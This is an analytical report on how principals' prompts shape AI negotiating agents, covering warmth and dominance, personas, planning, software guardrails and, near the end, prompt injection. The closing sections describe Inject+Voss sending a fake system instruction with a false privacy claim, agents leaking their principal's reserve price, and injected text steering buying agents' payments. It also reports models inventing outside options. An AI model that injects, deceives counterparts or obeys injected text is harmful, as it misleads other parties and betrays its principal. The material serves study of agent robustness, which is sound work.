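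Embeddings of the playbooks, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning and style, explained 63% of the variation. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that knowing the writer gives only about a quarter as much information as the text does. But embeddings contain so many numbers that a statistical model can also fit some of the noise.

These links between traits and results don't show which instructions were responsible. An agreeable person might ask for a fair split, or a conscientious one might cover more situations. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own objective "machine fluency", and they find that it also varies predictably with the kind of person writing.

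The MIT competition could help fill the gap. Vaccaro and colleagues gave entrants questionnaires on personality and mood, with extra questions on assertiveness and compassion, the two traits that most resemble dominance and warmth. The first version of their preprint does not compare the answers with the prompts or show whether experienced negotiators write prompts differently from beginners. Pungas, a professional in the field, wrote a prompt built on the weaknesses of language models, but he is only one entrant.

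People can also give instructions without writing a prompt. For *Project Deal*, one of Anthropic's two marketplace experiments, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each person's answers shaped their agent's system prompt. People are likely to give a price when asked for one, so an interview should leave fewer gaps than an empty text box. It also brings in facts that only the principal knows, but the agent may receive less of the person's own phrasing.

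*Project Deal* gathered the instructions before the trading began, as did the two larger collections. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI advisors, coaches and delegates in negotiations among several parties, criticizes the work of Vaccaro and Imas for leaving out how much control users keep. A user who can step in during the negotiation has less need to foresee everything, and might write a much shorter prompt.

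## Do warm or dominant instructions get better results?

Agents with warmer prompts did better on almost every measure in the MIT competition, mostly because they reached more deals. Dominant prompts helped in some exercises and made no clear difference in others. Entrants chose their own prompt styles, so these results don't isolate the effect of style as well as experiments in which researchers assign it. Those experiments have had less consistent results so far.

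### Warmth and dominance in the four exercises

Vaccaro and colleagues estimated their equation for warmth and dominance separately for each exercise. The logistic version, which predicts whether a negotiation ends in a deal, is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance

where p is the probability of a deal. The logarithm keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the scores are.

Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often in all four exercises. The table shows how much an agent's own gain changed with each extra point of warmth or dominance, first across all negotiations and then across completed deals only. An asterisk marks estimates that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

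| Exercise | Warmth, all negotiations | Dominance, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table (dollars) | 0.12* | −0.02 | −0.12* | 0.01 |
| Chair (dollars) | 0.06* | 0.06* | −0.02 | 0.08* |
| Job contract (points) | 2.23* | 0.52 | −0.66* | 0.56* |
| Rental contract (points) | 4.52* | −0.33 | −1.79* | 0.20 |

Fifty extra points of warmth are therefore associated with about $3 more per chair negotiation, compared with an average gain of $27.64, and 226 more points per rental negotiation, compared with an average of about 1,900.

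Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, sum up the competition by calling dominance "especially effective for claiming value". The completed deals over the chair and the job contract fit that description. When impasses are counted, though, dominance improved results only in the chair exercise, where a point of warmth helped just as much. In the table exercise, dominance made no clear difference, whether or not impasses are counted.

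When warmth stayed the same, a dominant prompt did not clearly make its own agent less likely to reach a deal. Walsh reports that aggressive agents were more likely to end up in an impasse, but the regressions support the narrower claim that the problem was mostly coldness rather than dominance. The Art of the Deal, an agent that others kept walking away from, scored 100 for dominance but also 0 for warmth. The one exception appeared when Vaccaro and colleagues added the counterpart's scores to the regression. A more dominant counterpart lowered the deal rate in the negotiation over the table, but not in the other exercises.

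Negotiation textbooks often recommend combining empathy with assertiveness, as Therapist 2.0 did. To test whether the combination has an effect beyond those of the two qualities separately, the researchers added a term for warmth multiplied by dominance. Across all negotiations, it had no significant effect on deal rates, gains, joint value or satisfaction. Only one of 24 such estimates was significant, a tiny negative effect on the joint value of completed job deals, and chance alone would produce about one false positive among that many. A prompt that is both friendly and firm seems to get the separate benefits of each quality, with no sign that combining them adds a bonus or that firmness weakens the effect of friendliness.

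### More deals on slightly worse terms

In the table, warmth has a positive sign over all negotiations and a negative one over completed deals. The rental contract shows how both can be true. For an agent with a dominance score of 50, the estimates are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.04 + 0.01 × warmth − 0.002 × 50

points per deal = 2,841 − 1.79 × warmth + 0.20 × 50

An impasse is worth 500 points, so the average over all negotiations is p × (points per deal) + (1 − p) × 500. Raising warmth from 20 to 90 has these effects:

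| | Warmth 20 | Warmth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted deal rate | 53% | 70% |
| Points per completed deal | 2,815 | 2,690 |
| Average over all negotiations | about 1,740 | about 2,030 |

The warmer agent gets 125 points less per deal, but it agrees much more often. The extra deals raise its average by about 380 points and the worse terms lower it by about 90, so it ends up 290 points ahead.

Vaccaro and colleagues report the logistic coefficient as 0.01, which could be rounded from anything between 0.005 and 0.015. The rise in the deal rate could therefore be as small as 9 percentage points or as large as 22. The direct estimate over all rental negotiations, 4.52 points of gain per point of warmth, doesn't depend on this coefficient and gives a gain of 316 points for the same change in warmth. That is close enough to the calculated total to suggest that the calculation is about right.

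The deal rate also explains why warmth raised joint value. Together, the two sides earned about 5,470 points from a completed rental deal and 1,000 from an impasse, so the higher deal rate alone would add about 730 joint points. The direct estimate, 10.43 joint points per point of warmth, also comes to 730. Among completed deals, warmth had no clear effect on joint value in either multi-issue exercise.

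More surprisingly, the same holds for counterpart satisfaction. Across all chair negotiations, 70 extra points of warmth go with a rating 0.35 higher on the seven-point scale. Across completed deals alone, the difference is only about 0.01. Agents that bought a chair were about equally satisfied whether the seller was warm or curt, and warm sellers got a higher average rating because they left fewer buyers without a chair. People would probably care more about the seller's manner.

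Warmth helped the other side more than it helped the agent's own principal. In the rental exercise, each additional point of warmth in an agent was associated with 4.55 more points for the agent and 6.50 more for its counterpart. The figures for the job contract were 2.24 and 2.97, and the two furniture sales showed the same imbalance. This is a drawback only for a principal who wants to do better than the other side, rather than simply to do well.

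In MIT Sloan's announcement, Vaccaro compares this result with Axelrod's tournament, where "nice" programs also did better. The comparison is loose, since niceness worked in the tournament because the programs met again and could punish a defection, whereas warmth helped the MIT agents by keeping a single conversation going until they reached a deal.

### What warm and dominant agents wrote

Vaccaro and colleagues counted features of the agents' messages to check that a prompt's style carried over into the conversation. The following figures compare scores of 20 and 90 on either warmth or dominance, with the other held at 50.

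Warmer agents asked more questions per message (about 1.06 compared with 0.78) and expressed thanks more often (0.86 times compared with 0.65). Their messages were also a few words longer and slightly more positive in tone. Dominant agents expressed thanks less often, and their negotiations ran nearly three messages longer, which counted against them on the competition's efficiency criterion. Warmth had no clear effect on the number of messages in a negotiation. Dominant agents also used more hedges such as "I think" and "maybe", even though the researchers had treated hedging as a sign of low dominance.

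The researchers treat questions as a sign that an agent is looking for information, which would fit the classic advice to learn what the other side wants. The published transcripts suggest that the questions may simply invite a reply. In the chair negotiation, Mr. Nice Guy asks "Does any of this make sense?", "What do you think?" and "Does that sound reasonable to you?". None of these would reveal what the buyer needs the chair for or what else the buyer might do. But a model may be less likely to walk away after an invitation to respond than after a flat refusal, and this could account for much of warmth's effect between agents. The question counts alone can't settle this, because agents that ask more questions differ in other ways too.

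Prompts affected the agents' wording more than their results. Warmth and dominance together explain 8% of the variation in how often agents said thanks and 6% in how often they asked questions, more than they explain for any of the main outcomes.

### How far to trust the comparison

For those outcomes, the two scores account for only 0.2% to 4% of the variation. That sounds negligible, but it understates the importance of style. A single negotiation depends on the agent's role, its opponent, and above all whether the talks collapse, and no prompt controls all of that. Someone choosing what to write cares about averages over many negotiations. The published figures allow a rough conversion:

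share of the differences between agents = R² × (variance of single outcomes) / (variance of agents' averages)

R² is the share of variation in single negotiations that the equation accounts for. For rental points it is about 0.008, single outcomes have a standard deviation of about 1,116, and the agents' averages have one of 208. The result is

0.008 × 1,116² / 208² = 0.23

Style thus accounts for nearly a quarter of the differences between agents in the rental exercise, about a tenth for the chair, and about a third for satisfaction over the table. These shares are large for two numbers that summarize a whole prompt, but most of the difference between good and bad prompts still comes from other things.

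If the warm prompts were also the more careful ones, those other things could also explain part of what looks like an effect of warmth. Vaccaro and colleagues deliberately kept their equation short, arguing that many extra variables could make the estimates unstable and obscure the two they cared about. They deal well with the opponents' style. Every agent met every other agent, so an agent's own scores are almost unrelated to its opponents' scores, and adding the opponents' scores barely changed the results. But this doesn't address other features of an agent's own prompt, which are present in every negotiation along with its warmth. With 197 prompts, the equation could have included one or two more variables, such as prompt length and the writer's negotiating experience, which would have made the finding more convincing.

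Warm agents' lower gains per deal don't prove that they give too much away, because warm and cold agents don't complete the same negotiations. Suppose that a warm rental agent gets the same terms as a cold one wherever the cold one would have agreed, and also closes some deals that the cold one would have lost. If these extra deals are worth about 2,280 points each, the warm agent's average falls from 2,815 to 2,690 without any additional concessions. Deals that nearly failed may well be worse than average. The published results can't show how much of the drop comes from these extra deals and how much from softer bargaining.

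The result also depends heavily on the scoring, which favored agents that tended to agree. An impasse was worth only 500 points, so an extra deal worth 2,280 was a great improvement. If another flat worth 2,500 points had been available to the tenant, the same extra deals would have made him worse off. His agent would presumably also have bargained differently, so the 2,280-point threshold is only approximate.

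Even in the table sales, agreeing was not always better for the principal than walking away. Each side gained about $50 on average from a completed sale, so the two sides shared about $100. If every sale had left both sides better off, all gains would have been between $0 and $100, and their standard deviation could have been at most $50. It was $63, so unless the data contain misread prices, some agents must have accepted prices worse than their outside options, as did the buyer who paid Therapist 2.0 $126 for the chair.

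The prizes raise another doubt because they encouraged friendly prompts by rewarding counterpart satisfaction. The deal rates and gains don't include satisfaction, so the scoring rule didn't produce those results directly, but it did affect which opponents the agents met. The average opponent was fairly warm, and a market of principals who care only about price might be much colder. Vaccaro and colleagues included the opponents' scores in their equation but no term for how the two agents' styles combine, so their results don't show whether warmth works equally well against a cold opponent.

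Vaccaro and Curhan accept much of this. They expect the best mix of warmth and dominance to depend on the kind of negotiation, the balance of power, the counterpart and the model. They propose experiments that assign warmth and dominance scores instead of measuring them afterward. Researchers could give agents every combination of the two qualities, pair each agent with every other, and vary the payoffs at the same time. They could also have an agent start warm and turn firm partway through. The scale would need testing too, since raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change an agent's behavior as much as raising it from 70 to 80.

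Vaccaro and Curhan review studies of human negotiators that suggest such differences. Jeong and colleagues found in 2019 that communicating warmly hurt people's results in single-issue bargaining, while Kopelman and colleagues found in 2006 that showing positive emotion helped people close deals and win concessions. The competition's results resemble both findings. Warm agents gained less per deal when bargaining over the table, but they reached deals more often in every negotiation. Sinaceur and Tiedens found that anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives, which matches Curhan's caution that warmth may matter less when one side needs the deal.

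### Early experiments with insults, begging and patience

Researchers began assigning personas to language models well before the competition. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 play three bargaining games. One copy always had ordinary instructions. The other either had the same instructions, was told to be cunning and to insult and humiliate its opponent, or was told to fake desperation and beg. Each pairing played each game 80 times.

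In one of the games, the first player has $100 to split, the players can exchange several rounds of offers, and both get nothing if they never agree. With ordinary instructions, the second player almost never got more than half. With the cunning persona, it came out ahead in 82% of the games that had a winner. But its average payoff stayed at about $49, roughly what it got without a persona. An agent that gets $70 in seven games out of ten and nothing in the other three would also average $49. The win rate left out ties, including games in which both players ended with nothing, so it didn't reflect the deals lost because of the insults.

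Bianchi and colleagues report that begging worked better, with the desperate persona improving payoffs by 20% against ordinary GPT-4. A desperate agent is hardly dominant, and it isn't exactly warm either, since it talks mostly about its own troubles. It probably benefited from GPT-4's tendency to compromise. In the paper's buying and selling game, GPT-4 tended to answer two competing offers with a price halfway between them, and final prices were strongly correlated with the seller's opening price (0.716). Against an opponent that keeps splitting the difference, an extreme first offer helps whatever the agent's tone. This may also be why dominance helped with the chair, since GPT-4.5's scoring of dominance included advice on opening offers.

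Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, tested patience instead of manner. They ran buyers and sellers on Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and told both agents either to be patient or that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, even on slightly worse terms. Each agent also knew the other's limit. To interpret the prices, the researchers used a classic result by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. If the seller makes the first offer, and rational players value a gain one round later at a fraction δ of the same gain now, then

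seller's share of the gains = (1 − δ of buyer) / (1 − δ of seller × δ of buyer)

When both are equally patient, this simplifies to 1 / (1 + δ). The split gets closer to even as δ approaches 1, while impatience favors whoever goes first.

Sellers got about 63% of the gains in the patient pairs and about 78% in the impatient pairs, which implies δ values of 0.59 and 0.28. For an item that cost the seller $1,000 and was worth $2,000 to the buyer, one sentence about being busy would raise the expected price by $150, from $1,630 to $1,780, even though the agents lost nothing real by waiting.

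Deng and colleagues always gave both sides the same instruction, but a principal controls only one. If only the buyer were in a hurry, with 0.28 for the buyer and 0.59 for the seller, the formula would give the seller a share of 86%. If only the seller were in a hurry, the seller's share would be 49%. Models may not follow the theory this closely, but a principal who writes "get this done quickly" can expect a worse deal.

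### Personality prompts in newer studies

Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 use the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology. The trait closest to warmth is agreeableness, which covers compassion, trust and cooperation. It is a risky substitute for warmth, because a model told to be agreeable may interpret that as an instruction to agree. People can write prompts that ask for friendliness without asking for agreement.

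*SOTOPIA-S4* (2025) reported the most extreme result. In its simulations, agents playing job candidates negotiated with an AI hiring manager. Highly agreeable candidates reached a deal 95% of the time, and disagreeable ones never did. The agreeable candidates also scored more points (5,227.5 compared with 4,180), but this gap is hard to interpret because the disagreeable candidates' points can't have come from agreed contracts.

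The effect was much smaller in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), where agents negotiated over a refund. Most talks failed regardless of personality. Highly agreeable agents reached agreement in 20% of cases, compared with around 10% for agents low in extraversion or neuroticism.

Two other studies found that agreeableness lowered scores. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) found that in low-stakes negotiations, agreeableness improved most ratings of the simulated conversations but did not increase the number of deals, and it moderately reduced the points scored. Real users also rated conversations more favorably when the AI was warm. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) found that in disputes between buyers and sellers, agreeableness lowered GPT-4's scores in both roles, while people's scores in comparable disputes were not significantly linked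 to any personality trait. GPT-4 and Gemini were also more likely to walk away when the two sides' personalities differed greatly, but people were not. Language models may follow an assigned personality more literally than people express their own.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. An agent's average gain is

average gain = p × g + (1 − p) × o

where p is the chance of a deal, g the gain from a deal and o the value of having none. A friendly or agreeable manner tends to raise p and lower g. In the MIT competition, many negotiations failed and an impasse paid little, so there was a lot to gain from a higher p. Where agreeableness doesn't produce more deals, as in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, only the lower g remains.

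How often talks fail depends on the model and the setup as well as on the persona. Deng and colleagues told their patient agents to be "strategic, aggressive" and limited their messages to bare offers and replies. When neither agent knew the other's limit, the agents still closed about 92% of the deals that could benefit both sides, so warmth could have prevented very few additional failures.

Newer models may also be harder to take advantage of when they are told to be nice. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment by Sakai and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one Big Five trait at a time set to its highest or lowest value. Agreeableness increased cooperation in all three models, and the other traits had little effect. Agreeableness also made the older models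 easier to exploit, while the newer ones kept cooperating with partners who cooperated back and grew cautious with those who didn't. The game involves no prices or haggling, so it is only indirect evidence about negotiation. If the pattern carries over, a warm prompt would reduce g less for a current model than it did for GPT-4o-mini.

The benefit may also have shrunk if current models reach agreement more often. Experiments that assign personas to the leading models of 2026, with real differences in outside options, would test both possibilities. The closest evidence from actual trading is Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on the results.

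## Does it help to tell the agent to prepare first?

Style accounted for less than half of the difference between good and bad prompts in the MIT competition. Preparation seems to account for some of the rest, judging by NegoMate, the overall winner. Its writer used chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

A language model produces text in small pieces, and each piece depends on all the text before it. An agent that replies to an offer immediately must settle on a position as it writes the first few words. If it first notes what the chair would sell for elsewhere, what the buyer might pay and the lowest price it will accept, it can use those notes in its reply.

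### What NegoMate had to work out

NegoMate's prompt requires an analysis in nine numbered parts, which Vaccaro and colleagues group into five areas. The agent has to state its role, rank its objectives and give an example of how each could affect the talks. It has to put a value on each item under negotiation and connect that value to its objectives. For the price, it sets an acceptable range and a walk-away point and looks for market facts to support them. It then considers what the other side probably wants and what each side knows that the other doesn't. Finally, it compares several strategies in a table and picks one.

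The agent condenses all this into a plan with six headings: opening stance, key arguments, concession plan, target outcome, bottom line and creative alternatives. The plan guides the rest of the conversation, though the agent may change it as it learns more. Negotiation textbooks recommend most of these steps. MIT Sloan points out that NegoMate went through them before every one of its nearly 400 negotiations in a single exercise, which no human negotiator could realistically do.

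Such notes contain information a negotiator should keep private. GPT-4o-mini could reason only by writing, and whatever it wrote was also its message to the other side. NegoMate therefore had to put its analysis inside labeled tags, and Vaccaro and colleagues mention technical safeguards in the prompt that kept counterparts from reading it. The tags only mark the analysis, so a program still has to remove it before delivering the message. Newer reasoning models avoid this problem by producing their reasoning separately from the reply.

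### Preparation in the chair sale

In the chair negotiation that Vaccaro and colleagues published, NegoMate was the seller, with the usual outside options of $40 and $120. The buyer opened at $80. In its notes, NegoMate listed getting the highest possible price as its main goal, and a quick sale, a good relationship and avoiding the $40 store as secondary goals. It planned to go down to $100 "but not lower".

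NegoMate turned down the $80, citing the chair's condition and its original price of $200, and asked for a better offer without naming a figure. The buyer offered $100. NegoMate asked for $120, and the buyer dropped back to $90. NegoMate then said it accepted the buyer's "offer of $100", although the current offer was $90. In its next message it treated the offer as $90 and proposed $110. The buyer didn't object to the inconsistency, and they settled at $100, which gave the seller $60 and the buyer $20.

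The plan worked here. A seller that only had to beat the store could have accepted the first offer of $80, and NegoMate got $20 more. But the $100 it set as its limit was a target, since any price above $40 beat the store. If the buyer had refused to go above $95, an agent that kept to this plan would have given up a $55 gain. The prompt asked for a target and a bottom line under separate headings, but the model still gave a target as its bottom line.

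The false acceptance was a different kind of mistake. NegoMate lost track of which offer was current, and analysis before the first message could not have prevented that. A careful buyer might have held NegoMate to the acceptance, or walked away from a seller that accepted a deal and then asked for more.

### Where NegoMate's lead came from

NegoMate came first in points earned in the multi-issue exercises, second in counterpart satisfaction and third in value created. All three measures depend heavily on how often an agent reaches a deal. According to the first version of the preprint, NegoMate reached one in 81% of its negotiations, compared with about two-thirds for the average agent.

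The job contract shows how much that was worth. A completed deal gave each side 2,142 points on average, and an impasse gave 500. An agent that closed 81% of its negotiations on merely average terms would therefore have earned

0.81 × 2,142 + 0.19 × 500 = 1,830

The average agent earned 1,634 points and the best one 1,882. The best agent must have been NegoMate because, judging by the published totals, the same agent came first in both multi-issue exercises. So about 200 of its 250 extra points came from closing more deals, and about 50 from getting better terms. The split is approximate because the 81% figure isn't specific to the job contract. Warmth also raised deal rates, but even a warmth score of 100 would predict a lead of only about 75 points.

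In the first version of the preprint, NegoMate ranked lower for value claimed, at the 93rd percentile, with about a dozen agents ahead of it. That measure probably refers to the chair negotiation, where price was the only thing to analyze.

All this evidence comes from one prompt among 197. NegoMate also avoided naming the first price and looked for mutually beneficial solutions, and the competition had no version of it without the preparation, so its results don't show which part of the prompt was responsible. Its score in each multi-issue exercise was about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, roughly where the best of 197 agents would fall in a normal distribution. Winning both exercises makes luck in individual conversations an unlikely explanation.

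The conditions also favored a prompt like this, because GPT-4o-mini did not reason unless told to, and NegoMate's checklist put back much of the negotiating knowledge that the organizers' preface had excluded.

### Planning and reasoning in newer models

Better evidence comes from experiments that run the same model with and without planning. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on cases from business-school negotiation courses. Each model negotiated first on its own and then with two added modules. The first module tracked the talks and inferred what the other side wanted, and the second set goals and tactics for every round. In one case, two copies of a model negotiated a job offer and were scored on the share of the largest possible joint gain they achieved. Pairs of MBA students averaged 0.874.

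| Model | Alone | With planning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | +0.010 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 | +0.017 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | +0.108 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 | +0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | +0.103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | +0.106 |

The gains were statistically significant for Grok-3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, among others, but Zhu and colleagues detected none for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Grok-4. They describe this as a benefit for weaker models that fades in the most capable ones. GPT-5 also had little room to improve, since it was already within 0.04 of a perfect score on its own. With 20 negotiations per model, a small improvement could easily have gone undetected.

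Weaker models also caught up when different models negotiated against each other. In the multi-issue cases, ERNIE-4.5 moved from 12th place to 7th once every model had the planning modules, and Grok-3-mini from 11th to 8th. Because both sides had the modules, these comparisons don't show how much a principal gains by preparing when the counterpart doesn't. The modules also updated the plan every round, which an instruction alone can't do. An agent that kept track of offers in this way might have avoided NegoMate's false acceptance.

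Built-in reasoning can also have a large effect. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) compared models in negotiation games with their reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning improved GPT-5's performance by 31.4% and raised its cost by nearly 400%, though the cost is still trivial for someone selling a chair.

More reasoning on top of that seems to add less. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, GPT-5.2 bargained over 720 supply contracts at low, medium or high reasoning effort and reached a deal every time. The average number of rounds fell from 2.95 at low effort to 2.53 at high effort. The experiment reduced a deal's value with each round, and on that measure the agents captured 70.7% of the possible value at low effort and 78.5% at high effort, with most of the improvement coming between low and medium. Without the reduction for delay, they captured 97% to 98% at every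 level.

The buyer's share did not change significantly either. This is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps one side beat the other, because both agents had the same setting, and a seller may gain nothing from thinking harder if the buyer does too.

What the agent reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the baseline agent used a standard method called ReAct, in which a model writes a thought before each action. Explicitly telling this agent to reason about its opponent at every step often made it perform about as well as agents using the paper's more elaborate method. The instruction also improved agents that already used that method.

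Such reasoning isn't always sound. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer guesses that an item cost the seller $300. The buyer later raises its guess to $350 because the seller is "holding firm", even though the seller has just lowered its price by $50.

How much would an agent gain if its picture of the other side were correct? The benchmark TERMS-Bench, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, can measure this because the counterpart is a simulator whose price limit, urgency and attitude the researchers know. They run the same negotiations three times. The agent first makes its own inferences, then receives the best estimate that the evidence allows, and finally learns the truth. Its shortfall from the best possible strategy splits into three parts:

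shortfall = (best strategy − truth known) + (truth known − best estimate) + (best estimate − own inference)

Each term compares average gains. The first is what the agent loses by bargaining badly even with full information, the second is what it loses through unavoidable uncertainty, and the third is what it loses through poor inference. Thinking about the counterpart can reduce only the third, while a better plan for concessions could reduce the first.

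Zhang and colleagues found that frontier models reached nearly all the deals they could but differed in how much they gained and how well they understood the other side. This weakens the case for copying NegoMate, whose lead came mostly from closing more deals.

Reasoning instructions can also affect reasoning models differently than ordinary ones. In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh tested four such instructions on GPT-4.1-mini, an ordinary model, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, using questions about how competing sellers choose locations. The effects depended significantly on the model. The questions involved no bargaining, but the result is a reason not to assume that a checklist written for GPT-4o-mini will suit a newer model.

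A general instruction to prepare carefully probably adds little for a leading model in late 2026, because the model already does something similar. More specific instructions may still help. The principal can rank her aims, state her target separately from her limit, and tell the agent to revise its view of the other side after each offer. She could also tell it to ask about the other side's needs. *LLM Rationalis?* found that active listening and empathetic probing made up 30% of human strategies but less than 5% of those used by the models it tested. In the same paper, the model most prone to inventing outside options was o4-mini, a reasoning model, so a principal who objects to bluffing should forbid it explicitly.

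A simple experiment is still missing. Researchers could run NegoMate's prompt on a current reasoning model, with and without the instruction to prepare, against opponents that are not told to prepare.

### Leaving the numbers to ordinary software

Pungas, whose agent Inject+Voss competed against NegoMate, draws a different lesson from the competition. He argues that a reliable negotiator should combine a language model to read and write the messages, conventional algorithms to do the arithmetic and check the limits, and fixed rules in code to stop anyone from reinterpreting an agreement. His employer, Pactum, sells automated negotiation, so he has a commercial interest in the view that a language model alone isn't enough.

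Independent evidence supports him for weaker models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, although their prompts contained the payoff formulas. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the flagship models. Simplifying the prompt by removing the discount for delay did not significantly reduce these errors in the weakest group. A program that calculates the profit before the agent can accept would have blocked all of these contracts.

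Such a program needs only two rules for the chair. It must reject any price of $40 or less, and it must let the agent accept only the offer currently on record. The second rule would have caught NegoMate's false acceptance.

The first rule matters less for flagship models, at least for contracts as simple as these. But a check takes almost no effort, and a company that negotiates thousands of contracts has good reason to guard against rare errors. Software can also set the offers, as the conventional programs did when they beat small language models in the freight market.

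The principal's instructions still have to include the right limit. If the program had taken its limit from NegoMate's own notes, it would have enforced $100 and turned down profitable sales. The instructions also have to put a price on anything else she might accept, since code can't otherwise compare $95 and a free delivery with $100.

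## What happens when instructions target weaknesses of the other agent?

Most of the instructions described so far would make some sense to a human negotiator, but others work only because the counterpart is a language model. The main example from the MIT competition is Pungas's agent, Inject+Voss, which used prompt injection. This means sending another agent text that it treats as an instruction.

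The model receives the principal's orders and the counterpart's messages as one long sequence of text. Developers label the parts and train models to give the principal's orders priority, but the model still has to decide which requests to follow. Kasbah's agents did not have this weakness because they could exchange only a few fixed kinds of message, none of which could change their rules.

Negotiation makes the judgment harder. An agent that summarizes web pages can ignore every request it finds on them, but a negotiating agent has to consider the other side's requests, because ordinary ones like "please repeat your offer" and "which terms matter most to you?" help the two sides reach a deal.

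### Inject+Voss in the competition

Inject+Voss got its opponents to state their final offers by sending a message that looked like a system instruction and falsely said their answers would stay private. It then held out for the best offer. If an opponent didn't fall for this, the agent went on answering offers with Voss's question, following acceptance rules that partly conflicted.

Vaccaro and colleagues published one of Inject+Voss's chair sales. The buyer opened at $100. After the injected message, it raised its offer to $120 in a single reply, although Inject+Voss had not named a price. Inject+Voss accepted and gained the whole $80, while the buyer paid exactly what the store would have charged.

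Through the injection, the seller got an actual offer at the store's $120 price without conceding anything. The price was not a secret, since the buyer had already mentioned it in its first message, as did the buyers in all the other published chair negotiations. Pungas noticed that once agents had disclosed their preferences, they seemed bound to honor them.

Information alone can do little to help an agent. In *When Agents Meet*, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, warranty and delivery date. Sellers who were told what the buyer cared about most got worse results, and the share of failed deals rose from 13% to 22%. These sellers conceded the models, colors and interiors that buyers wanted, while final prices moved by less than $1,000. Inject+Voss, by contrast, could benefit from what it learned simply by accepting the offer.

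Vaccaro and colleagues rank Inject+Voss second in value claimed, while Pungas reports that it won the category. It did very well by either account, but the published sale can't be typical, since no agent averaged more than about $49 in the chair exercise. The competition didn't include a version of the agent without the injection, so its results don't show how much of its success came from the injection rather than from its reluctance to accept ordinary offers.

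### The penalty in counterpart satisfaction

Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which kept it from a top place overall. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that its opponents found the negotiations deeply unsatisfactory, and they compare this with research showing that exploitative tactics damage relationships between people.

Failed negotiations could explain the low ranking just as well. Opposing agents' ratings averaged about 5.7 after a completed chair sale and 3.4 after an impasse. If the agents' averages follow a normal distribution, an agent 12% from the bottom in the chair exercise would score about 4.7. With p as its deal rate,

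5.7 × p + 3.4 × (1 − p) = 4.7

and p is about 0.57, compared with 0.68 for the average agent. An agent that keeps rejecting offers could easily fall that low, even if no opponent resented the trick or noticed it.

The penalty also depended on the organizers' decision to include satisfaction in the judging criteria. It would not matter to someone who is selling one chair to a stranger and cares only about the price. Lost deals would matter to her, but the value-claimed score already counts those as zero, and Inject+Voss still came second on that score. A company that expects to deal with the same supplier again has more to lose, especially if someone at the supplier reads the transcript.

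### Injection, bluffing and probing

A bluff is a false claim about the world, and it can fool people as well as models. The Art of the Deal, for example, may invent rival bidders. A probing question need not contain anything false. Therapist 2.0 asks about the other side's alternatives, as a person might. Pungas found that just asking agents to repeat their offers often revealed their limits.

An injected message imitates someone with the authority to give the agent orders. The one from Inject+Voss also contained the lie that the other side couldn't read a message addressed to it, so injection and bluffing can overlap. But a human negotiator would probably not believe that lie.

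The distinction matters for defense because a filter that catches fake system instructions will let a polite question through. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* gives the example of an agent selling a used car for $15,000, with orders not to reveal that its principal would take $12,000. The buyer asks for the lowest price the principal would accept, and the agent tells him.

### How well newer models resist

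*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested models as buying agents in a simulated market where businesses could put manipulative text in their descriptions. Instructions injected this way often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the business that used them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics, but in the restaurant market, the stronger of two injections won the manipulative business an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments. False credentials and invented reviews also won extra payments from the small open models.

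Inject+Voss faced only GPT-4o-mini, the smaller sibling of GPT-4o, so its opponents were probably much easier to trick than today's agents.

Other tests of injection have found low success rates. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), attempts to extract money or favors from customer-service agents succeeded about 2% to 6% of the time in a group of settings that included a second-hand marketplace. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% meant about 60 successes in 12,000 attempts, so a company whose agent meets thousands of counterparts can't treat the risk as zero.

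These figures may understate the danger in negotiation. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared injections that had a fixed goal unrelated to the agent's task with injections designed to produce a wrong result close to that task. The table gives success rates on one of the paper's two test sets.

| Model | Unrelated goal, one try | Unrelated goal, three tries | Goal close to the task, one try | Goal close to the task, three tries |
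|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.0% | 1.0% | 8.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1% | 2.1% | 14.4% | 32.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 35.3% |
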